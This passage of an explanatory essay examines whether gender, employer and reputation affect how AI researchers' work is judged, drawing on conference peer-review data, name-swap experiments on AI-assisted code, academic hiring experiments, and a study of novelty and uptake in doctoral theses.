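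Lower scores could also mean that the papers were weaker. Citations are some evidence against that: by July 2020, papers with women as first authors had received an average of 6.2 citations, compared with 4.4 for men's. According to the study's abstract, women received fewer citations per paper, but for the 2020 papers this was true only of last authors. A few months of citations are a poor measure of quality, and one or two very popular papers can raise the average of a small group.

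### Employer and reputation in peer review

Decisions at the same conference are clearer evidence that professional background has an effect. When two papers had the same average score, area chairs were more likely to accept the one from a top-ten university. The advantage was statistically significant and equivalent to 0.15 points of reviewer score, about the same size as the gap between male and female first authors. Most of the effect came from papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell. Having a well-known last author also improved a paper's chance of acceptance.

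Papers from those three universities gained most when they were already online under the authors' names, an advantage equal to 0.67 points over similar papers that were not. Papers from universities outside the top ten gained only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. This fits the idea that a famous name helps when people can see it, although area chairs may also have known of strengths the scores missed.

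More than a fifth of the area chairs worked at Google or DeepMind, but Google's papers had no detectable advantage. Microsoft's 92 papers did worse than other papers with the same scores, as if their scores had been half a point lower. Tran and colleagues tested many institutions separately, so one or two of these results may be due to chance.

An MIT affiliation may help AI investigators in peer review at least as much as being a man does. But the study covers machine learning papers in general, and reviewers may judge an audit or a paper on loss of control differently. Acceptance is also rather random. Tran and colleagues estimated that if the 2020 conference had reviewed its accepted papers again, it would have accepted only 66% of them.

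### Experiments that change only the name

Peer-review data cover different papers by different people, and those papers may differ in quality in ways the data don't show. An experiment can avoid this problem by showing everyone the same work and changing only the name on it.

Refresher's *Gender gap v AI* describes an experiment, which it attributes to Harvard Business School, in which two groups judged identical code that they believed an engineer had written with help from AI. One group thought the engineer was a woman, the other a man. Participants questioned the woman's basic abilities much more, and male participants penalised women 26% more than men. Lean In, an organisation that campaigns for women at work, describes what seems to be the same experiment and says that women were twice as likely as men to be seen as less competent.

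The experiment is good evidence of a double standard about using AI. It is weaker evidence about how people judge findings, because all the participants knew that the engineer had used AI, and some may have suspected women of depending on it more. They might have judged women and men more equally on unaided work, or on a report of a fault in someone else's system.

Older experiments on academic hiring contradict each other. Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012), in *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, sent 127 science professors the same application for a laboratory manager job. The professors rated the applicant more competent when the name was male. Williams and Ceci (2015), in *National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women on STEM tenure track*, asked 873 academics to choose between equally strong candidates for a professorship. The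 academics preferred women by two to one, except for male economists, who had no preference.

The level of the job may be one reason the results differ. A student's ability is uncertain, so a stereotype can influence the judgement. The candidates for professor were all plainly excellent, and the academics may have wanted more women colleagues. If so, an unknown woman who reports a fault in an AI system might face more doubt than a famous one. The hiring experiments didn't test this, and choosing a colleague is different from deciding whether a claim is true.

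An experiment on AI findings would need to vary profession as well as gender. Readers could receive the same warning about a chatbot from a male or female security engineer, or from a male or female sociologist, and then say whether they believe it and whether the company should delay the product. If the experiment used only a male engineer and a female sociologist, a difference in belief could come from either gender or profession. Readers' answers to the two questions could also differ, because someone might believe the warning but think the fault too minor to justify a delay.

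### New ideas and who uses them

In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) studied whether other researchers use new ideas from people in under-represented groups. They analysed about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. A program extracted the main concepts from the text and recorded the first thesis to link any two of them. They measured a thesis's novelty by the number of new links it made, and its uptake by how often later theses used those links.

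For example, a student might be the first to link "face recognition" with "skin type". If her thesis contains four new links and later theses use them 12 times in total, its novelty is four and its average uptake is three per link.

Students whose gender or race was under-represented in their discipline introduced more new links, but later theses took up each of these links less often. The two effects can partly cancel out. For example, if one group's students average 10 new links with 4 uses each (40 uses) and another's average 12 with 3 uses each (36 uses), the second group introduces more new links but has less influence overall.

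Hofstra and colleagues conclude that science undervalues these contributions. The ideas themselves may partly explain why they were taken up less. Students of the under-represented gender tended to link concepts that were further apart in meaning, and later researchers used such distant links less, perhaps because fewer people knew both subjects. Some new links may also have been bad ideas that others were right to ignore, and the method does not measure whether a link was correct or useful.

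The study measures what other scholars do, not whether companies change their products or governments change the law. It also covers all disciplines and ends before most current AI research. Still, the mechanism could apply to work that joins two fields, such as an audit for racial bias that uses tools for looking inside a model. Few safety researchers and ethics researchers write together, so few readers might be equipped to build on work that combines their methods, whatever the investigator's gender or race.

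Students from under-represented groups who wrote these theses were less likely to go on to a successful research career than other students whose new links had similar uptake. Some of the people best placed to develop an unusual idea may therefore have left research before others could take it up.
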